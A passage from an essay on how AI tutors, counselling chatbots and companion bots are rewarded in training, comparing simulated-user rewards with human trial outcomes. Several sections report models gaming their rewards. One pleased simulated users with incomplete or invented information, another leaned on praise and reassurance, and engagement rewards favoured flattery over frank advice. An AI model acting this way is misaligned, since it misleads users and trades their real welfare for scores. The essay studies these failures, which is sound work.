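The reward also changed habits that were not explicitly part of it. Macina and colleagues classified the 27-billion-parameter tutor's moves before and after training. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0 to 21.8 percent of its moves, presumably because a student who explains a step leaves useful notes. Guiding questions rose from 23.2 to 41.4 percent. The gates reduced the share of moves that supplied answers from 15.5 to 2.2 percent.

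Requests for the student to work independently fell to zero. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help so that the student can manage alone, but the benefit appears over several problems, and each of these lessons covered only one. Affirmation stayed at about 2 percent, since encouraging a simulated student was not rewarded.

### Two counts of leaked answers

*The Assistance Dilemma* retests the tutor from the first experiment. In the new test, the tutor gave away the solution in 83 percent of conversations, whereas the tutors trained with a penalty had done so in 5 to 25 percent by the original count. Something about the measurement must have changed, because the rate for the untrained model that the tutor started from also rose, from 29 to 93 percent. The higher rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the earlier training failed.

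The problems are an unlikely cause, since the second experiment appears to have used 494 of the first's 500 test problems, leaving out only those without a suitable variant. The judge changed from Gemma 3, a fairly small open model, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may notice more. The definition also became stricter. The first judge was told to reject tutors who revealed too much too early, but to let them clarify things when the student was stuck. The second judge had to reject any tutor who named the method before the student's first attempt, even inside a question. Differences in the tutor's own instructions could have contributed too. To separate these causes, someone could have both judges apply each definition to the same conversations.

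By the new count, the earlier training reduced leaks only from 93 to 83 percent, so whether it taught the model to withhold answers depends largely on what counts as an answer. The student's solve rate is less open to such dispute, because 6,561 is the right answer by any definition.

Another way to judge manner is to ask practitioners what they would be willing to do. In a trial with 165 pupils in five British schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025), expert tutors revised each message the AI drafted until they would have been happy to send it themselves. This avoids writing a definition, but the standard is then whatever those tutors find acceptable.

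### What pupils can do without the AI

Experiments with people can detect differences that a simulated student cannot show. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some high school pupils one of two mathematics tutors based on GPT-4 and gave others no AI. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had instructions designed to protect learning. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey, with four 90-minute sessions. Both tutors greatly improved pupils' grades on practice problems, but pupils who had used the ordinary version did worse than the group without AI once they had to work alone.

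Two later studies also compare work done with and without AI. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* reports a trial with 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs, about half of whom got early access to an AI system. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes research on 26,811 Chinese school pupils.

| Students | Practice or homework, with AI available | Later exam |
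|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils with ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Turkish pupils with the protective version | 127% higher | Loss largely removed |
| Students in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) | 2.56 points higher | 2.47 points lower, which could be chance |
| Chinese pupils using AI | 18% higher | 20% lower |

The middle column resembles the reward in the first tutor-training experiment, which tested the student while the tutor's help was still visible. A developer who rewarded practice grades would prefer ordinary GPT-4 to no AI, but rewarding exam results would reverse that preference. The results also support people who object to telling students the answers because of its effect on learning. The pupils whose learning suffered most had the tool that gave answers most freely, and an exam showed this without anyone having to judge a conversation.

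AI tutoring doesn't generally reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI improved test scores but did not change how much students thought they knew, so asking them would have missed the benefit. The paper also calculated an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

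### Does withholding answers help?

In Sierra Leone, teachers in 24 of 48 mathematics classrooms used Google's Gemini for about two lessons a week over eight weeks. An outside organisation wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. About 76 percent of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions, and 2 percent gave direct solutions.

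This does not show that the questions caused the gain, because the other classrooms had ordinary lessons, rather than a version of Gemini that gave answers. The teachers also planned the lessons, led discussions and, according to the report, provided the relationships that learning depended on. Pupils already strong at mathematics gained the most.

A two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools had a less encouraging result (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*). Some pupils used the exercise website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks questions rather than giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what other research would predict from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

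The median pupil messaged the tutor in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and many messages were one- or two-word answers. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an American education news site, that Khanmigo could work well for a keen student but "most students don't use it that way".

The simulated students were much more cooperative. In both training experiments, they were told that a test was coming and that it was best to work with the teacher. A tutor trained on them never has to win over a twelve-year-old who would rather guess, so it may become very good at a kind of questioning that many real pupils ignore.

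Withholding help to make students think for themselves can also reduce learning among those who do take part. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook to study for an economics exam. Some had unrestricted access to an AI tutor, and others could use it only after a period of reading alone. Those with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher. The restriction limited when students could ask for help, not whether the tutor would give answers, so the result doesn't contradict the Turkish trial.

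Teachers and researchers treat exam results as evidence about when a tutor should withhold help. They are treating withholding help as a cause of learning, which can work well with some students and badly with others. If withholding answers were instead part of what good tutoring is, exam results could not count against it, just as a large readership does not count against the claim that a letter is tactless.

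An average across many kinds of tutor cannot show which manner of tutoring works. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), 19 classes had coaches that guided students without giving the answer, while 25 had assistants that explained course material and homework questions when asked. To find out which approach works better, researchers would have to randomly assign similar students to one or the other.

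### How long to wait before testing

A test right after a lesson measures whatever the student still has in mind, whether or not it will last. In a small companion experiment in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found that AI help made students more accurate on the next question, but the effect on a short test a week later was small and too imprecise to be sure of. The period a reward covers also affects which habits a tutor keeps after training. Training favors withdrawing help gradually only if the reward depends on what the student does several problems later.

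A fair test of a specific skill, such as solving quadratic equations, would use new problems, allow no help, and come some weeks after the last lesson. If the goal is to pass an exam on Friday, that exam is a reasonable test. A test of lasting understanding might come a year later, but by then other teachers, other lessons and the student's home life will also have affected the score.

Real students also make a poor source of rewards, because their scores vary for many reasons besides the tutor. Suppose researchers assign pupils to two tutors at random, and the difference between the tutors is worth d standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, they need about

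15.7 / d²

pupils per tutor. For a difference of 0.25, that is about 250 pupils each, and for a difference of 0.07, about 3,200. Assigning whole classes together, as schools often do, increases the number.

GRPO also requires the student to be in the same state at the start of each attempt, because it compares several attempts at the same task. A program can reset a simulated student eight times, but no one can reset a human pupil after a lesson on long division.

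Trainers will therefore probably keep rewarding tutors for results on quick tests of simulated students. They can still check those tests with human trials, by recording the simulated gains of several tutors and seeing whether they predict how each tutor's human pupils do a month later. Until someone does this, we won't know how well a simulated gain of 0.25 stands in for human learning. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that they had not validated their method with real students, and Macina and colleagues treat the question as open.

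### What a test leaves out

If a parent wants a child to be able to do long division, a test given some time after the tutoring measures nearly everything the parent asked for. Most of what people admire in a tutor, including clear explanations, well-chosen questions and knowing when to stop helping, matters largely because it helps pupils learn. Pupils whose tutors do these things well would score higher on a good enough test, even though it doesn't assess the tutoring directly.

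A sarcastic tutor might get the same results as a kind one. A parent who says "She can do long division now, but he made her cry every week" is reporting both a success and a wrong, just like someone who says "the list is sorted, but the names have leaked." Some of the damage might show up in later results, such as whether the girl drops mathematics as soon as she can, but the parent can object before then. A reward based only on test scores gives a tutor no reason to be kind unless kindness raises the scores.

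Some people also want a pupil to have worked the method out. Suppose two pupils do equally well on every later test, but one discovered the method and the other heard it from the tutor. Anyone who still thinks the second lesson fell short is treating discovery as part of what counts as achieving the goal, as Suits treated the rules of golf. This is a coherent aim, and a gate that stops tutors from handing over the method suits it well. But the usual argument for making pupils work things out, which Macina and colleagues also give, is that they remember and understand more. That argument fails for any pupil who would have learned as much from a plain explanation.

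In other subjects, the test is hard to mark. A tutor who teaches essay writing succeeds if the pupil later writes better essays alone. An examiner can check this without knowing anything about the tutor's manner, so by that standard the tutoring has an independent result. But the examiner has to judge the essays, and as Stenhouse argued about history, no list of expected answers can replace that judgment. A program that rewarded the tutor with an automatic essay score could produce a tutor who teaches pupils to use long words and many commas.

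## Is the client's recovery the independent result of counselling?

Counsellors can also use tests to measure results. On the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, people rate how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as sleeping badly or taking little pleasure in things. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. If a client's total falls from 18 to 7 over three months, anyone can see the change without having heard the sessions. The score depends on how clients say they feel, whereas a pupil's long division is right or wrong whatever the pupil thinks. But neither test measures what the counsellor or tutor did.

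On the *treatment view*, a change of this kind is the result of counselling. *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* illustrates the medical model behind this view with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria no matter who provides them. The counsellor's manner then matters only if it affects the client's symptoms.

On the *constitutive view*, being heard and understood is part of what the client came for. Someone who tells a counsellor about a miscarriage that nobody in the family will mention may leave with something they wanted, regardless of their questionnaire score a month later, and a counsellor who listened badly could not have given it to them.

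Many clients want both. Most research on the relationship between client and counsellor, however, asks only whether it helps to cause recovery.

### Rogers's conditions for change

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, did more than anyone to persuade counsellors that understanding matters. His 1957 paper "The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change" lists six conditions:

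1. The client and the therapist are in psychological contact.
2. The client is vulnerable or anxious, because their experience does not fit their picture of themselves.
3. The therapist is genuine in the relationship.
4. The therapist accepts the client without conditions.
5. The therapist understands the client's experience from the inside and tries to convey this.
6. The client notices the acceptance and understanding, at least a little.

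Rogers claimed that if these conditions last for some time, constructive change will follow, and nothing else is necessary. He described the change separately from the conditions, as less inner conflict and more energy for living, and proposed that researchers measure both to find out whether the conditions led to the change.

Rogers therefore claims that the relationship alone causes recovery, which is still a separate state that a researcher can check. Calling the conditions "necessary" does not make them part of recovery, just as sunlight is necessary for a harvest but not part of it. On the stronger, constitutive view, a client whom nobody understood has missed part of the result even if they recover.

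Bruce Wampold and Zac Imel's contextual model, a modern rival to the medical model, is also a causal account. According to *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder*, it holds that therapy works through a genuine relationship, the client's expectations, and specific ingredients that foster hope.

### The alliance and recovery

Researchers usually call the relationship the *alliance*. Edward Bordin, an American psychologist, divided it into agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on its tasks, and a bond between client and therapist. Clients answer questionnaires about statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other".

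*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger et al., 2018) combined 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95 percent confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). It was almost the same, 0.275, in 23 samples of people who had therapy remotely, mostly over the internet. The alliance accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in outcomes (0.278 squared). If both measures followed a bell curve, about 59 percent of clients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average outcome, compared with 41 percent of the others.

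This correlation could arise even if the alliance had no effect on recovery. Clients who already feel better by the fourth session may warm to their therapist as a result. Some clients may also be easier to get on with and easier to help. And when clients fill in both questionnaires, a cheerful mood could raise both scores.

Flückiger and colleagues found some evidence against each explanation:

- When researchers measured the alliance in the first five sessions, before most of the improvement could have happened, the correlation was still 0.22. It rose to 0.30 near the end of therapy.
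- In 66 studies that also adjusted for matters such as how ill clients were at the start, the adjustment lowered the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured.
- When independent observers rated the outcome, the correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.25 when clients rated it.

The alliance and the client's symptoms seem to influence each other. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* describes an analysis of individual patients' data in which a better alliance and milder symptoms reinforced each other over the first seven sessions. According to *Psychotherapy Works*, therapists who build better alliances on average also have somewhat better results, which is hard to attribute to easy clients unless some therapists get more of them.

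A direct test would assign clients at random to a good or a bad alliance. Flückiger and colleagues consider this impossible, both ethically and conceptually, since an alliance depends on the client as well as the therapist. But an experimenter can assign a therapist's manner. In 2008, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues did this for sham acupuncture in a trial of 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome. After three weeks, 28 percent of those on a waiting list reported adequate relief, compared with 44 percent of those whose practitioner said little and 62 percent of those whose practitioner was warm and attentive.

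Chatbots would make such experiments easier in psychotherapy, because researchers can change a program's warmth without changing its other instructions. Researchers would still have to justify giving distressed people the colder version. If warmth did relieve symptoms, that would show it is an effective part of treatment, which is consistent with the treatment view.

### How little therapies differ

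In 1936, the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig compared the rival schools of therapy to the race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* after which the Dodo declares that everybody has won. Wampold and colleagues tested this idea in 1997 by combining the results of trials in which every therapy was a serious attempt at treatment. They estimated that the true differences between therapies were at most about 0.2 standard deviations.

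Pim Cuijpers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2008 from 53 trials for depression. Non-directive supportive therapy, which derives largely from Rogers, did worse than the other therapies, but only by 0.13 standard deviations.

People often attribute the therapies' equal results in trials to the relationship between client and counsellor, since every therapy has one. Different techniques could also produce equal results by different routes, as different sorting programs produce the same list. The trials do not distinguish between these explanations. They also compared therapies mainly by their effects on symptoms, so they cannot show that being understood is a result in its own right.

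### Clients with no symptom to reduce

A widower who sees a counsellor two months after his wife's death may be sleeping badly and crying every day, but he is not ill. The World Health Organization now recognises prolonged grief disorder, and researchers have scales to measure it, but most bereaved people never develop it. The widower may want to talk about his wife to someone who isn't tired of hearing about her, rather than to grieve less.

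In 2008, Joseph Currier, Robert Neimeyer and Jeffrey Berman reviewed 61 controlled studies of help for the bereaved. On average, the help had a small effect when it ended and no reliable effect later, although it did more for people who were having marked difficulty. On the treatment view, most counselling for ordinary grief therefore achieves little, but on the constitutive view it may still have given the widower what he came for.

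This defence of bereavement counselling could also excuse almost any counselling that clients like. In a programme that began in Massachusetts in 1939, counsellors befriended and advised boys for about five years, and the organisers used a coin toss to decide which boy in each matched pair took part. Joan McCord traced the men thirty years later and reported the results in 1978. About two-thirds of those who had taken part said the programme had helped them. Yet the participants as a group were more likely than the others to have committed a second crime or to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and they had died younger.

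Even someone who thinks the boys' friendships with their counsellors were valuable in themselves should be appalled by this. Being understood can be part of a good result, but other things must matter too.

### Goals that take shape during the sessions

Anyone who measures recovery with a symptom scale also assumes that the client and counsellor know at the start what they want to change. Flückiger and colleagues reproduce part of the fifth session with a man in treatment for generalised anxiety. He begins by trusting the therapist, as the expert, to show him how to get over his worries, and complains that keeping a diary of his thoughts is silly. He soon recalls the motorcycles and long hair of his life before marriage. He wonders whether he has lost the good parts of his wild side and admits that he is afraid to look at it honestly, so having fewer worries is no longer all he wants.

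Counsellors can measure progress towards personal goals. Goal attainment scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968, gives each goal five levels of success, from −2 to +2. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded the symptoms, social connection and self-chosen goals of 305 users of a mental health chatbot.

Once a client's goal is written down, an outsider can often check whether the client has reached it. But the counsellor helped to choose the goal. A counsellor who steered a client towards an easy one, such as writing in a diary every day, might soon have a perfect score to report. To explain what was wrong with that score, we would have to judge whether the conversation had helped the client work out what he wanted. A chatbot rewarded when its clients reach their goals would have the same reason to steer them towards easy ones.

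### Trials of AI counselling

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. The app prompted people to use it every day for four weeks, and they could then use it if they wished for another four.

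The trial's report in the journal *NEJM AI* gives large effects of 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating problems. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) mentions an average fall of 51 percent in depression symptoms, but that figure includes improvement that would have happened anyway. Over eight weeks, depression scores fell by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waiting list.

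Users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies.

Because a waiting list offers no conversation, the trial can't show whether people benefited from Therabot's techniques, its manner, or simply having something to write to every day. Reviews of other trials, including later ones, have generally found smaller effects. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, 14 of them at high risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers programs that teach people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents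 (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning fewer symptoms.

| Chatbots tested | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots | −0.21 | −0.14, which could be chance |
| Cognitive behavioural chatbots | −0.40 | −0.03, which could be chance |
| Chatbots for students, against little or no help | −0.41 | −0.44 |
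| Chatbots for students, against another conversational program | +0.17, which could be chance | No reliable effect |

A stricter statistical method made even the first figure for depression compatible with no effect. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year.

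The last row of the table comes from two trials that compared a program called MYLO with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitates a Rogerian therapist, mostly by turning what people type into questions. The trials were too small to rule out a worthwhile advantage for either program.

Researchers can also assess a chatbot's manner without measuring symptoms. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that scored AI sessions on the scale used for human therapists. The chatbots showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt their techniques to the individual. Yesil reports that generative chatbots showed more empathy than rule-based ones, but that users formed no stronger alliance with them than with other active conversational programs.

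### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Recovery takes weeks, and trainers can no more reset a client than a pupil. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, a project at the Chinese company Tencent, used a simulated user's mood instead. Training went as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a user with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.
2. The model in training replies to the user's opening message.
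3. DeepSeek-V3 works out how the reply would make the user feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message.
4. The conversation continues for up to ten turns. It ends early if the user's emotional goal is met or the score falls to zero.

If e_T is the final emotion score, the reward for the whole conversation is

r = e_T / 100

Wang and colleagues call this a "verifiable emotion reward", although the number is a language model's estimate of how an imaginary person would feel. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 500 situations such as academic stress and quarrels with friends. They used GRPO and PPO, an older method that uses a second network to predict the reward. Some versions had to write out their reasoning before each reply. The table shows average final scores, first in supportive conversations and then in general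 chat.

| Model | Support | General chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| Trained with PPO, no written reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Trained with GRPO and written reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| Trained with PPO and written reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The best version nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, at supportive conversation, but remained far behind it in general chat. During training, it used much more praise and what the researchers call deep empathy, while advice stayed rare. Its instructions may have encouraged this, because it was instructed to chat as if with a friend and to improve the friend's mood or bring the two closer.

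DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the tests, so the model may have learned what DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested an RLVER-trained model with three other judge models. Each cell below shows the untrained Qwen model's score, then the RLVER model's.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
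|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench, the support benchmark used for RLVER | 9 → 47 | 8 → 53 | 32 → 65 |
| EQBench3, role-play and analysis of conversations | 43 → 44 | 43 → 44 | 32 → 32 |
| EMPA, support over a whole conversation | 15 → 26 | 16 → 15 | 23 → 19 |

The large gains on SentientBench remain with a different judge, so the model did not merely learn what DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. But they hardly carry over to the other two tests. The model seems to have improved much more at raising the score of this kind of simulated user than at emotional support as other benchmarks define it.

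Many language models are also too agreeable when they simulate people seeking support, as Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*. Wang and colleagues tried a more demanding simulated user, which was more reserved and accepted 33 percent of the model's approaches instead of 52 percent. Models trained with this user did worse, even when tested with equally demanding users. One likely reason is that a user who reveals little gives the model little to learn from. This is a problem because many people who need counselling reveal little at first.

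### What mood at the end leaves out

Wang and colleagues point out that the emotion score correlates strongly with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that a student of Rogers designed to measure his conditions. This supports using the score to measure how well the user feels the conversation is going. But Rogers thought those conditions would cause recovery, and he never proposed that they replace it.

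Some effective help makes people feel worse first. Therapists often treat phobias by having clients face what they fear, which is frightening at the time. In 1986, James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall asked students to write for fifteen minutes on four consecutive days. Those who wrote about the facts of a traumatic experience and their feelings about it were in a worse mood straight afterwards than those who wrote about trivial subjects. But they made fewer visits to the student health centre over the next six months. Later experiments have found small benefits on average.

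Suppose a woman has not driven since a crash, and two conversations about it go like this:

| | The model reassures her that there is no hurry | The model helps her plan a short drive |
|---|---|---|
| Mood before | 40 | 40 |
| Mood at the end | 75 | 35 |
| Reward | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Driving a month later | No | Yes |

If half of a group's conversations were reassuring and half were not, GRPO would give the reassuring ones an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The rule that ends a conversation when the score reaches zero adds to the problem, because the conversation may end before the model can help with a painful subject it has raised.

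A skilled counsellor can often end a hard session on a hopeful note. RLVER's simulated users also have hidden intentions, so one who secretly wanted a push might feel better after making the plan. But that depends on DeepSeek-V3 correctly guessing how such a person would feel. Asking it for the woman's mood a month later would still produce a guess, because she is simulated and won't spend that month driving or staying at home. A simulated pupil's answer to a new sum, by contrast, can be checked.

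Positive feeling can be a misleading measure even of how a client is doing in the moment. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, used a program to score how positive two replies from people seeking help were. A perfunctory "Thank you" scored 0.758, while a reply that showed real commitment to change scored 0.583, perhaps because it admitted that the change would not be easy.

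They therefore rewarded their model when the user later expressed values it had tried to encourage, such as independence or kindness. This reward captures something that a measure of mood misses, but people can express a value without acting on it. In their tests, a conversation could end as soon as the user gave thanks and the positivity score reached 0.6, so a polite "Thank you" could still count as completing the task.

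### Criteria that change during the conversation

Someone in distress may need comfort at first, then help in understanding what happened, and later encouragement to act. Huang and colleagues argue that a reward should change accordingly. Before each of the model's replies, a second model reads the conversation so far and writes a new rubric. It lists criteria under three kinds of support and gives each kind a weight:

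- *Affective* support recognises and accepts the user's feelings.
- *Cognitive* support helps the user understand the situation.
- *Proactive* support strengthens the user's ability to move forward.

The weights add up to 1. A judge model scores possible replies on the criteria, and the reward is

r = w_aff s_aff + w_cog s_cog + w_pro s_pro

where each w is a weight and each s is the average score for that kind of support. Suppose a comforting reply scores 0.9 for affective, 0.4 for cognitive and 0.3 for proactive support, and a reply that offers a new way of seeing the problem scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4.

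| Weights (affective, cognitive, proactive) | Comforting reply | Reply with a new perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Early: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Later: 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

To train the model that writes the rubrics, the researchers collected 2,800 pairs of replies and had three people compare each pair. They rewarded rubrics that scored the majority's preferred reply higher and gave the most weight to the kind of support most common in that reply. After training, the rubrics usually gave affective support the most weight early in a conversation, and cognitive support overtook it around the eighth turn. On 166 new pairs, the rubrics scored the preferred reply higher 59 percent of the time and the other reply higher 29 percent of the time, with the rest tied.

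This reward entirely replaces the simulated user's mood, so it rewards manner. Yet it raised mood more than rewarding mood did. On SentientBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, a model trained this way scored 91 and the RLVER model scored 47. A version with equal weights for the three kinds of support scored 64, and one with six fixed criteria scored only 42, so both the changing weights and the changing criteria seem to matter. The result fits Rogers's idea that a good manner causes improvement, at least for simulated users. But the new method also scores every reply separately, which gives the model more to learn from than one score per conversation.

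Fifteen people with psychology-related backgrounds then chose the best of three replies without knowing which model had written each. They picked the new model's reply 51.5 percent of the time, RLVER's 24.6 percent, and MICA's 23.9 percent. MICA had beaten RLVER by 32 points on SentientBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, but these readers chose the two about equally often.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DELTA*, reward another aspect of manner, how closely the emotions in a counsellor's reply match those in the client's words, voice and face. They want replies that suit the client's feelings without rigidly copying them. However, if all three express the same mixture of emotions, the formula gives its highest reward to a reply with exactly that mixture, so a counsellor who sounded as hopeless as the client would score very well.

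Rubrics that change with the conversation can avoid this mistake, but they depend on the preferences of people who compare replies without knowing what later happened to the client. To find out whether a chatbot should shift from comfort to understanding at the eighth turn, researchers could randomly assign real clients to chatbots that shift earlier or later. They would then have to measure the clients' symptoms some weeks afterwards and ask whether they had felt understood.

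## What, if anything, is a good conversation for?

People who ask for a letter, a lesson or help with depression have named something they want, but two friends talking over lunch may want only the talk. If we describe their conversation without words like "funny", "attentive" or "dull", we are left with two people taking turns to speak, which fits a good conversation and a bad one equally well. Of the four tasks, the case for an independent outcome is therefore weakest for conversation.

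Some conversations have a purpose outside the conversation itself. A traveller who phones to book a train wants a ticket for the right train, and anyone can check the ticket without hearing the call.

### Talk that serves a task

A traveller who gets the right ticket may still complain that the system asked three times where they were leaving from. Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, trained a bus-information system on simulated callers. The ordinary reward was 20 points for completing the task, minus 10 for failing and 1 for each further turn. Their best version also took off points for signs of annoyance, such as interruptions and repeated questions. The success rate rose from 92.4 to 94.3 percent, and the calls became shorter.

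Callers were mostly annoyed because the system had failed to understand them, so avoiding annoyance also helped complete the task. But Shi and Yu tried a version that used a randomly chosen caller's sentiment for the 64 percent of turns where they had no matching data, and it still reached 93.8 percent. Much of the gain may have come from heavier penalties for long calls rather than from knowing how callers felt.

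Task success and user sentiment can also differ. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a language model to look things up and make bookings for simulated users. One reward depended on whether the user's next message was positive, neutral or negative, and another on whether the user got what they had asked for. Sentiment is scored from −1 to 1.

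| Reward used in training | Tasks completed | Average sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 |
| Sentiment only | 49.0% | 0.404 |
| Success only | 56.9% | 0.339 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 |

The model rewarded only for sentiment pleased users the most and completed the fewest tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that it could please a simulated user even with incomplete or invented information. With a different starting model, the same reward slightly raised task completion. When about a hundred people rated each system, the one trained with both rewards scored 4.22 out of 5 for how users felt, against 4.05 for a version without emotion or reinforcement learning. The researchers did not mark that difference as statistically significant.

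When people book a ticket, the manner of the conversation matters to them and researchers can score it, but it is still separate from the result, because a user can get the right ticket after a maddening call.

### A flatterer and a friend

When people talk for its own sake, there is no completed task to check. Oakeshott's view is that the point of such talk lies in the conversing. Even on that view, some things could count as results, such as the speakers wanting to talk again, and companies that offer chatbots as companions can measure several of them.

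To compare these measures, suppose a woman has told her brother not to bring his children to her wedding, and the two have stopped speaking. She describes the quarrel to a flatterer and to a friend. The flatterer says she was right and her brother is selfish. The friend says she was unkind and should call him. Suppose the friend is correct.

### How long people chat, and whether they come back

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked on an app from the company Chai Research, whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They argued that the critical property of a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is, and that users' behaviour already shows this. Their method had three steps:

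1. They labelled millions of past replies automatically. Under one label, a reply was engaging if the user went on to send at least two more messages. Under another, it was satisfactory if the user did not press the button that replaces a reply with a new one.
2. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels.
3. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

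The chatbot did not change, so this was selection rather than reinforcement learning, which the researchers saw it as a first step towards. They gave different versions to separate groups of new users for thirty days. The table shows the change compared with no reward model. Retention is the share of users still using the app on the thirtieth day.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
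|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not replace the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that predicted whether users would keep talking lengthened conversations most but did least to bring people back. A company that wanted return visits but rewarded length would have chosen the wrong model. Length also depends on things unrelated to what anyone says. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3 percent shorter.

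Rewarding length helps the flatterer if the woman enjoys going over her brother's faults. The friend might also do well by starting a long argument. But if the friend persuades her to ring her brother straight away, she will stop typing, and the friend's best advice will be labelled unengaging.

A reward for return visits can credit either the friend or the flatterer, since the user may come back because she values frankness or because she wants comfort. She may return to the flatterer more often because she and her brother are still not speaking. If they had made up, she would have one less reason to open the app on the thirtieth day.

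Irvine and colleagues did not measure how users fared. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more, so this result does not show that long chats make people lonely.

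Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different types of chatbot. People talked to the one with an expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and typed to the ordinary version for 4.4. For the same amount of daily use, those with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely at the end than those who typed. A chatbot that holds people's attention longer is therefore not always worse for them, so the length of use alone is not enough to judge whether it is good for them.

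### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The woman can do this before she speaks to her brother, so her rating may not reflect how the advice turns out. She will probably approve of the flatterer for taking her side, and she may give the friend a thumbs-down for the most useful sentence in the conversation.

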